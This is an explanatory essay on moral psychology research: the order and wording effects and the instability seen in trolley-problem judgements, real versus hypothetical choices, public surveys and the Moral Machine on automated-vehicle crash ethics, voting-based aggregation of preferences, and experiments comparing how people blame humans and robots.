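People's verdict on the switch case depends partly on whether they have just read the footbridge case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented such cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who judged the switch first tended to accept it and still condemn the push. Those who started with the push also tended to condemn it, and then to judge the switch more harshly. The order affected the philosophers about as much as the other two groups.

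The 2015 study found the same pattern. The average rating of the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a change from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for the push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. When the switch came first, 24% of people rated the two actions the same, compared with 45% when the push came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried several ways to reduce the effect of the order in which people saw the cases. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected by the order. Among professors who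 specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Wording mattered even more than order. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, so the expected number of survivors was the same. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the descriptions said how many people would "be saved", compared with 79% when equivalent descriptions said how many would "die".

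These philosophers' answers to the second disaster moved towards the answers people usually gave under the wording they had read first. This counts against one defence of them, that "200 people will be saved" might naturally mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better. If that explained their answers, the wording should have had the same influence on the second disaster as on the first.

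It is less clear whether order also changes the principles that philosophers accept. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), a blog post about the earlier study, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch before the push, but only 46% after seeing the push first. Schwitzgebel suspected that they were choosing principles to justify verdicts they had already reached. The 2015 study didn't replicate this result, with 59% endorsing the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other.

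A more charitable reading is that the order of the cases affects which features of the switch case people notice. Someone who has just read the footbridge case may notice more readily that throwing the switch kills somebody, and this could improve her judgement. But if so, people who read the switch case first, including ethicists with years of training, overlooked something important.

Order effects also bear on Thomson's change of mind about the bystander. In a comment under Schwitzgebel's post, Ezio Di Nucci describes an experiment in which people first read either the ordinary switch case or Thomson's version, in which the bystander could turn the trolley on himself. When they read Thomson's version first, the intuition that the bystander may turn the trolley disappeared. Her argument might still be sound, since the new case may reveal a problem that was there all along. But the experiment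 is a reason to check whether the argument or the order of the cases persuades people.

### The same person asked twice

Researchers usually measure order effects by comparing two groups of people who see the same cases in different orders. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such comparisons alone can't accurately estimate how far a change in presentation moves people's judgements, and that researchers also have to question the same person more than once.

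For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), the same two researchers gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing only the characters' names. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

On average, 14% of the answers crossed the midpoint. The average reversal covered about 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts near the middle. The rate was 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, 10% for the footbridge, and 20% for a case where someone can press a switch to divert poison gas from five workers to one. The gas case closely resembles the trolley switch, so judgements about the switch, which changed most with the order of the cases, also seem to be unstable over time.

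Reversals are a concern only if people had no good reason to change their answers. Just 16% of the people who returned for a third round said they had changed their mind through thinking about the cases or discussing them, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. People who had reversed an answer once were also more likely to reverse again, which we wouldn't expect if they had found a convincing argument. This evidence is imperfect because people are often wrong about why they changed an answer. Some reversals may also be due to carelessness, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

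Almost half of the participants never reversed an answer. Instability matters most when researchers classify people as consequentialists or deontologists from a single dilemma, because about one in seven will land in the other category a week later. In six studies with 719 people in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found that the way researchers ask can also reverse which of two acts people judge to be morally better.

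In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeated their questions many more times. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two experiments, each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to notice, the researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their characteristics.

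In one of the repeated pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life and patient B would gain twenty. B would also be able to work longer hours. A had waited five years for a kidney, while B had waited three, and A had an elderly dependant. A was underweight and B was obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time across all sessions.

For each pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the share of occasions on which a person chose whichever patient they chose more often. Stability was at least 99% for the three easy pairs in this experiment, but 86% to 88% for the three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis made the same choice every time for all six pairs.

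The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each characteristic and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the less stable that person's choice tended to be. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the pair above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it.

These were small samples of online volunteers with nothing at stake, and the analysis left out 30 of the 82 people recruited because they answered too few questions. People who drop out might well have less stable judgements than people who stay, so the figures could overstate how stable judgements are. Doctors or patients might also answer differently.

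### Disagreement, instability and training data

A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish stable disagreement from random choice. If a group splits evenly over whether patient A or patient B should get a kidney, half of them might always favour A and the other half B, or everyone might have no settled preference and pick at random.

To see why, let $q$ be the share of people whose usual answer is A, and let $e$ be the probability that someone departs from her usual answer on any one occasion. If $e$ is the same for everyone, the expected share of answers for A is

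$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

When $q$ is one half, the result is one half whatever $e$ is.

Asking people the same question repeatedly can show whether a near-even split comes from random choices or from disagreement between people. If everyone had chosen at random in the kidney pair above, the average stability over twenty repeats would have been about 59%, which is above 50% because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. Actual stability was 86%, so most people had a fairly settled preference, and the near-even split came mainly from disagreement between them.

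Disagreement between people and instability in one person's answers need different solutions. When people disagree, someone has to find a fair way to decide between them, such as a vote or Millar's proposal that each passenger state her preference in advance. Millar's proposal works less well if a passenger's answer is unstable, because a week later her car may be following an answer she would no longer give.

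A system trained on one answer per question has the same problem. Its training data include both people's usual answers and their departures from them, without labels to distinguish the two. If someone departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, a model that perfectly predicted her usual answer would still seem wrong on 14% of her answers. Two of her answers to the same question, if independent, would differ about 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14$). This noise comes from the people and is added to any instability in the system itself.

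If departures are random, asking enough people will still show which side has the majority, but the majority will look smaller than it is. By the formula above, a true majority of 68% would appear as about 63%. Other people's answers don't solve the problem for a model of one person's values, so she would have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard cases, which are the most informative about where a person draws the line, are also the ones where her answers are least stable.

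The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were trained on all of their sessions, and the extra data probably raised their agreement. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

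A person who thinks two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney may reasonably choose patient A one day and patient B the next, so an unstable answer isn't always a mistake. A model trained on only one of those choices will learn a preference that she doesn't have. Her indifference also doesn't settle who should get the kidney, because the choice matters to both patients.

### What people say and what they do

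Even a perfectly stable answer to a vignette might not predict what the person would do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this with a real choice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students first answered ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, one at a time, and found an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock.

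Another 83 students only read about the situation. According to ScienceAlert, 66% of them said they would press the button and sacrifice the one mouse. Students who faced the real cages were about half as likely to refuse, so roughly five in six of them pressed it.

The students' earlier answers to the ten dilemmas didn't predict who would press the button. But among those who pressed it, students who had given more utilitarian answers tended to press sooner and reported less doubt and discomfort, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*.

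The failure to predict the choice is weaker evidence than it seems. So many students pressed the button that there wasn't much variation to predict, and a single choice is an unreliable measure of a person's outlook. The earlier dilemmas mostly concerned human deaths, so the victims and the harm also differed. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out both differences in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. Some students also said afterwards that they had seen through the set-up.

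Colman and colleagues add that the mouse study was not the first of its kind. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes their earlier work, in which participants decided whether to take a meal from one child in a Ugandan orphanage so that five others could eat. The decisions affected real donations. More people acted than in a standard trolley case, but a lost meal is much less serious than a death. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found that moving the problem to a more familiar setting reversed the effect of the agent's role on people's judgements in the standard trolley case. This is a reason to be cautious about applying judgements about a trolley bystander to a driver.

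A later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, had 794 participants in two experiments decide whether to let two people receive real, painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. The recipients were working with the researchers. This time, answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. This undermines the strongest reading of the mouse experiment, that hypothetical answers do not predict behaviour at all. Physical distance from the recipients had no significant effect on the choice, which is surprising because people object strongly to pushing by hand in vignettes.

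Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third switched. Those who switched mainly wanted to spread the harm fairly, so that the same person didn't suffer both times. A test of stability would count them as inconsistent, even though they were applying one principle across both rounds. Some of the instability in other studies could have a similar explanation, though this is less plausible where the victims are fictional and none reappear from one week to the next.

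None of these experiments reproduces an emergency on the road. The students in the mouse experiment had 20 seconds to decide, and participants in the 2015 order study typically spent 49 seconds on the first case even when nobody told them to reflect. A driver whose brakes fail may have a second or two, and may be too frightened to compare outcomes. Vignettes can show which features influence people's judgements and how stable those judgements are, but not whether a driver would act on them.

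These experiments are more informative about how people judge the choices of others. Bialek (2019) notes that few of us will ever face a real trolley dilemma, but that we readily judge other people's decisions as "moral backseat drivers". Most of us would be in that position after a crash involving an automated vehicle. The programmer's position also resembles that of someone answering a vignette, since she chooses a response in advance and is not in danger herself. If she consults the public, she should ask the same people more than once and vary the order of the cases.

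## Surveys of what people want vehicles to do

Since 2015, researchers have asked many people what an automated vehicle should do when it cannot avoid killing somebody. Most of these surveys change the trolley story by putting one of the possible victims inside the vehicle. Respondents could one day be that passenger, and also the customer deciding whether to buy the car.

### Approving of one car and buying another

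*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of about 1,900 people in the United States. In the first, with 182 participants, 76% said it would be more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

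People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a relative. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral. But when they imagined a relative in the car, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

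These answers don't contradict each other, since someone can admire a sacrifice without wanting to make it. They do create a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do. Suppose eleven car owners will be in a crash like the one in the first survey. One will be the passenger, in her own car, and the other ten will be pedestrians. You are one of the eleven and equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of dying is then:

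| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1 in 11 | 11 in 11 |
| Your car protects you | 0 in 11 | 10 in 11 |

The protective car lowers your risk by 1 in 11, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 10 in 11, compared with 1 in 11 if no one did.

Governments often deal with social dilemmas by making everyone cooperate, for example by requiring vaccinations before children start school. In the fifth survey, 376 people considered either a human driver who could sacrifice themselves to save pedestrians or an algorithm that could sacrifice its passenger. They thought the sacrifice about equally moral in both cases, but were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms. This is only a hint that people want to bind machines by rules more than each other, because average support for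 enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale even for algorithms.

In the sixth survey, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a car under such a law. The median rating was 21 out of 100, compared with 59 without the law. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the adoption of safer vehicles. The warning depends on people buying as they say they would. Participants had just imagined dying in a rare kind of crash, some with their child beside them, and were predicting whether they would buy a kind of car that was not yet on sale. The researchers acknowledge that the gap may not last.

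They also list three aims that may be incompatible for anyone who designs or regulates these algorithms: being consistent, avoiding public outrage and not discouraging buyers. A vehicle that always minimises deaths is consistent but hard to sell. One that would hit a bystander to save several pedestrians, but would never sacrifice its own passenger to save them, would sell better. Its maker would have to explain why it minimises deaths only when the person sacrificed is outside the car.

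### The Moral Machine

Surveys of this size can vary only a few features of a crash. To vary nine at once and compare countries, researchers at MIT and elsewhere built the Moral Machine, a game-like website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

In every scenario, the brakes of an automated vehicle fail. Two pictures show who will die if it stays on course and who will die if it swerves, and the visitor clicks the outcome she prefers. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy riding in the vehicle. The twenty possible characters also include a baby, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal and a cat.

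A session has 13 scenarios, one of them completely random. The other 12 cover six contrasts, with two scenarios for each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status. In each one, the software randomly sets which group dies if the vehicle does nothing, whether one group is inside the vehicle, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible scenarios, so visitors almost never see the same one twice.

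### Isolating one attribute

A single answer on the Moral Machine is hard to interpret. Someone who saves the passengers in the example above might care about the boy's age, or might blame the pedestrians for ignoring the signal. The researchers separated these influences with conjoint analysis, which compares how often people spare characters with and without a given attribute, averaging over everything else in the scenario.

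In a hypothetical example, visitors judge 400 scenarios that each pit a young pedestrian against an elderly one, and the software randomly places one of the two in the vehicle's path.

| In the vehicle's path | Scenarios | Visitors spare the young person | Visitors spare the elderly person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young person | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Elderly person | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 100 |

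Visitors spare the young person 75% of the time and the elderly person 25% of the time, so the effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same answers show a preference for inaction. The vehicle stays on course when visitors spare the person who isn't in its path, which happens 60 + 160 = 220 times, or 55%. It swerves the other 45% of the time, so the effect of inaction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If the software had always put the elderly person in the vehicle's path, visitors would have spared the young person 80% of the time, and nobody could have told how much of that came from a reluctance to swerve.

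In the real data, the effect was 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for inaction. An effect of 0.49 means visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. Visitors almost never saw a scenario twice, so this figure doesn't show how much they disagreed with each other and how much each visitor's answers would have varied on repeat.

The method also assumes that people's answers don't depend on the scenarios they saw earlier. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found are a reason to doubt this, although the Moral Machine varied the order of its scenarios, which should keep these effects from systematically favoring one attribute.

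The sizes of the effects depend partly on which groups the site paired. The main analysis includes contests between young and old but none between two young groups, where some young people die whatever the visitor chooses. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expect that giving such same-type contests equal weight would halve five of the nine effects, including that of age, and leave the effect of numbers unchanged. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of each preference than of how much stronger one preference is than another.

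### Which preferences are strong, and where

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally, and only weakly preferred to spare women, to spare pedestrians over passengers, and to stay on course. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

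To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped the countries with the most similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many countries in East Asia and the Islamic world, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

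The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had an especially strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. These are differences of degree, so a country with a relatively weak preference for the young can still favour them over the old.

Some of the variation correlates with social conditions. People in countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. The researchers don't claim to know the causes. But if people value an executive above a homeless person because they live with inequality, a manufacturer that followed local preferences would build that inequality into its cars.

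### Letting people choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to let one group die and could not say that the vehicle should ignore a characteristic. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one characteristic at a time. Half had to choose which group to save, and the other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

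When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. About 80% wanted vehicles to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every attribute except the number of lives. In a separate study of 993 people, 89.9% preferred to allow a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considers age, gender and status.

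In a published reply, Awad and colleagues point out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds better than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though both describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this problem and run another study with more neutral wording, in which the vehicle decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% of respondents now wanted to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

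The reply also says that visitors who wanted the vehicle to ignore age could have ignored it in their choices, for instance by always keeping the vehicle on course. If enough had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is a fair point, because every Moral Machine scenario offered some other basis for choosing. But a visitor has to think of such a strategy, and someone who believes a car should ignore age may still choose to save a child when the only alternative is saving a pensioner.

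Better evidence comes from sliders that visitors could adjust after a session to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint representing equal treatment. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most still favoured the young, but the most common setting for social status was equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the person's earlier choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices. But the pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider in question, so the starting position probably doesn't explain all of it.

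Both teams found that people want vehicles to save more lives and to ignore social status. Their results on age conflict, and their samples and methods differ too much to show which result is closer to what the public wants. Germany's ethics commission had already rejected distinctions based on personal features, including age.

### Who answered, and what the scenarios left out

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues reply that the national differences match known cultural groupings, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise. This supports the comparisons between countries more than the percentages within each country, because internet users interested in driverless cars could differ from their neighbours in similar ways everywhere. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers shouldn't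 treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

In the scenarios, it is also unrealistically certain who is a doctor and who will die. Goodall's formula multiplies how bad each outcome is by its probability, and on the Moral Machine every probability is 0 or 1. The answers are therefore relevant only to how bad people consider each outcome, not to whether they would accept a 10% risk to a passenger to spare a pedestrian a 60% risk, which is closer to what a vehicle would have to decide. The researchers acknowledge this too, and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

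The designers included gender and social status among the attributes but left out race. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that this omission is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically grounded. Bigman and Gray imagine a survey that forces choices between black and white pedestrians. If it revealed a racial bias, hardly anyone would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. Anyone who would disregard that bias has to explain why the preference for women or executives deserves more respect.

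### Point of view and time to think

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) tested whether answers to Moral Machine scenarios depend on whose perspective people take and how long they have to decide. In the first of its seven studies, participants chose between saving one pedestrian and saving one passenger. They took the perspective of the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to decide.

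Among the hurried participants, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time. Point of view mattered somewhat less. When participants imagined being the pedestrian, 22.8% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 32.4% when they imagined being the passenger. Most people therefore sacrificed the passenger even when they imagined being the passenger, as *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* notes.

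That majority is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian. Both surveys weighed one life against one, but Frank and colleagues showed pictures of a person on a crossing and asked people to click on an outcome, which may explain much of the difference. Neither percentage is safe to quote as the public's view of that choice.

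The comparison between hurried and unhurried people also has a flaw. The survey software didn't enforce the time limits, so the researchers removed slow answers from the hurried group and fast answers from the unhurried group, about a quarter of the sample. The remaining groups may therefore differ in the kind of people they contain as well as in how long they had to answer.

The seventh study avoided this problem by enforcing the limits in a Danish laboratory, where 128 people each made 84 decisions. The scenarios varied in the number of people, the presence of children and whether pedestrians obeyed the signal. The percentages show how often participants sacrificed the pedestrians:

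| Point of view | Hurried | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

Here, respondents' point of view affected their answers more than time did, which makes it harder to treat survey answers as impartial. In the online studies, observers answered much like people who imagined being the passenger. Frank and colleagues suggest this is because most observers often travelled by car. A survey of frequent drivers may therefore underrepresent pedestrians' interests even if it never mentions a point of view.

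Frank and colleagues interpret the hurried answers as deontological and the slower ones as utilitarian, in line with Greene's dual-process account. But with one life on each side, counting deaths favours neither, so sparing the pedestrian could be a learned habit of not hitting people on crossings. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* reports that participants with four seconds to react were reluctant to change lanes, while those with one second were not, which suggests instead that extra time made people more deontological. The time limits in that experiment were much shorter, so both results may be right. Survey designers still have to decide how long people get to think, and that decision will affect the answers.

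### Whether preferences can justify a policy

In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris objected to using surveys to decide whom a vehicle may kill, because even a perfect survey would tell us only what people prefer. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, quotes Harris as calling it "outrageous in the extreme" to settle this question by sampling preferences. Survey respondents click on a picture without giving reasons, but Harris thinks that resolving a dilemma means weighing the considerations on each side and giving morally persuasive reasons for the result.

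Harris is right that it takes a further argument to get from "most people prefer this" to "a vehicle ought to do this." The Moral Machine's researchers mostly avoid drawing that conclusion. They say that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, but that policymakers should know about them because people won't buy or tolerate vehicles whose rules they find repugnant. Surveys are suitable for that purpose. For example, a government that refuses to give children priority will probably have to explain that choice after a crash.

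Savulescu agrees with Harris that preferences need ethical support, but wants to give them a larger role. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, so theory alone won't settle policy either. He proposes adjusting theories and public values to each other until they fit. One of his examples is a rescue boat that can reach either one sailor or five before a storm. Harris's view that every life has an equal claim implies tossing a coin. But utilitarianism favours saving the five, and so would people choosing a policy without knowing which sailor they will be. In a survey by Savulescu and his colleagues, 107 of 109 members of the public also chose the five. Savulescu thinks this agreement makes saving the greater number a highly plausible policy.

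Savulescu's own surveys show the difficulty with the method. People choosing who should get scarce medical treatment also preferred to save non-disabled people over disabled people. Savulescu thinks there is a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed people equal consideration, so in those cases he would let the argument override the preference. He admits that it isn't clear how to decide whether to revise the theory or reject the intuition. If public preferences count only when a good argument supports them, his position is closer to Harris's than it first appears.

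### Building a decision from votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, do take the step that Harris objects to. The team included three of the Moral Machine's researchers. They argue that since nobody has an agreed set of ethical principles to program, a vehicle can follow society's aggregated opinions instead. Their proposal has four steps:

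1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. They used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. Use each person's choices to build a model of what she would prefer in any scenario.
3. Combine these models into one that approximates everyone's preferences.
4. When a vehicle faces a dilemma, use the combined model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

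The vehicle would resort to voting only if no technical means could avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that a project its researchers had described as purely descriptive became a proposal for automating decisions.

Even someone who accepts votes as a guide faces a problem with consistency. Suppose a vehicle could kill its passenger, a jaywalker or a cyclist, and three voters rank the outcomes from least bad to worst:

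| Voter | Least bad | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Passenger dies | Jaywalker dies | Cyclist dies |
| Ben | Jaywalker dies | Cyclist dies | Passenger dies |
| Cara | Cyclist dies | Passenger dies | Jaywalker dies |

Each voter ranks the three outcomes consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ann and Cara would sacrifice the passenger before the jaywalker, Ann and Ben would sacrifice the jaywalker before the cyclist, and Ben and Cara would sacrifice the cyclist before the passenger. A vehicle that followed the majority on every pair would have no stable ranking, and whichever outcome it chose, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative.

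Voting rules can also be inconsistent without a cycle. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an outcome more points the higher she ranks it. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five outcomes and two equally common rankings, *x, u, v, y, w* and *y, w, x, u, v*. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, *x* beats *y* by 6 points to 5. If *u* and *v* become impossible, first place is worth 2 points and *y* beats *x* by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed which of the two she prefers.

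Their system avoids both problems by giving every outcome a single score. In the version they use, the predicted probability that a voter prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(\mu_a - \mu_b)$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the scores are equal. A majority prefers whichever outcome has the higher score, and scores can't go round in a circle. The researchers prove that, under this model, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under a wide range of voting rules. In practice the vehicle can skip the election and pick the outcome with the highest score, which makes the system similar to Goodall's scoring program with the public supplying the scores.

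The combined model is consistent, but it can overrule a majority. Suppose it scores the three outcomes 1, 0 and −1 for both Ben and Cara, from least bad to worst in each person's ranking. Ann chooses more predictably, so her scores are further apart, at 2, 0 and −2. If the combined model averages the scores, the passenger's death gets (2 − 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33, the jaywalker's gets 0, and the cyclist's gets about −0.33. The vehicle adopts Ann's ranking and sacrifices the passenger before the cyclist, although Ben and Cara both disagree. Ann prevails because her answers are more predictable, which is a strange reason to give her more say over who dies.

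Any consistent ranking of these three outcomes must overrule a majority on at least one pair. Surveying more people wouldn't necessarily help, since Ann, Ben and Cara could each represent a third of the population. How often real majorities form cycles over crashes is an empirical question. A combined model that gives each outcome one score can't measure this, because it rules out cycles from the start.

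## Experiments that compare judgements of humans and machines

To test whether people judge machines and humans by different standards, psychologists write two versions of a story that differ only in who makes the decision, and give each participant one version at random. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change from human to machine must be the cause. Most surveys about self-driving vehicles can't test this because they don't include the same questions about human drivers.

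In some of these experiments, participants judge what the agent should do or may do, which can reveal whether people expect different choices from humans and machines. In others, participants are told what the agent did and judge how bad it was, which can reveal a difference in blame. Many apparent conflicts between results come from comparing answers to these two different questions.

### The repairman and the robot

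In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues introduced the mine-train story that Chen and Xie later used. In the story, either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can switch a train away from four miners and towards one. Participants say whether switching the train would be permissible. They then learn whether the agent switched it or did nothing, and say how much blame the agent deserves.

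*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews earlier work and reports that people in the 2015 study blamed the human considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot only slightly more. They also called the sacrifice permissible more often when a robot would make it. Later writers have often cited this as evidence that people expect machines to choose the option that saves more lives.

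The evidence that people would more readily permit a robot than a human to switch the train was weak from the start. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the original answers of 127 people and found that 73.5% would permit the robot to do so and 65.4% would permit the human. The p-value was 0.36, so a gap at least this large would appear in 36% of such experiments even if people made no distinction. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The article also mentions later American replications in which people applied indistinguishable norms to the robot and the human.

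The result on blame has held up better, though not completely. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reported three further experiments, in which most participants also saw drawings of the agent. The agent could be a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary computer system. In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the man much more for acting. They judged the humanoid robot and the computer system much as they judged the man.

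The contrast also depended on the wording. It appeared when the story said the agent might "switch the train onto the side rail" and disappeared when the agent might "direct the train toward the single miner". The second experiment, the largest of the three with 941 people, did not reproduce the contrast even with the neutral wording. People blamed every agent more for acting than for doing nothing. The third experiment, with 423 people and a slightly different story, barely reproduced it.

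Malle and Scheutz conclude that people judge only mechanical-looking robots differently from humans. This conclusion goes a little beyond their data. In the first experiment, a direct comparison of the mechanical and humanoid robots gave a p-value of 0.11, so the difference in how people judged the two may be due to chance.

### The same story in Japan

Komatsu and colleagues tested whether the pattern was specific to Americans. Their first experiment gave a translated version of the mine-train story to 503 people in Japan. The second gave a harder case to 811 Japanese students and 518 American online workers (numbers before exclusions). In that case, the agent can stop the train only by opening a chute through which a miner will fall to his death.

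The table shows the average blame in four comparisons from the two articles. Participants rated blame on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible, and higher numbers mean more blame.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment (mechanical robot) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment (mechanical robot) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
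| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, both countries, chute | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, doing nothing reduces a human's blame by more than it reduces a robot's, and in the first two rows it doesn't reduce the robot's at all. In the 2016 experiments, this is mainly because people blamed the robot much less for acting. In the 2021 experiments, people blamed the two about equally for acting, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

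Part of the explanation may be how the researchers handled people who refused to blame a machine. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% of participants who judged an artificial agent wrote that it was not a proper target of blame, for example because it had no moral capacities or its programmers were responsible. Many of them set the blame slider to zero. If a third of a group answers zero and the rest average 45, the group's average is 30, which looks like leniency. Komatsu and colleagues left such people out of their main analysis and found no leniency towards robots that act.

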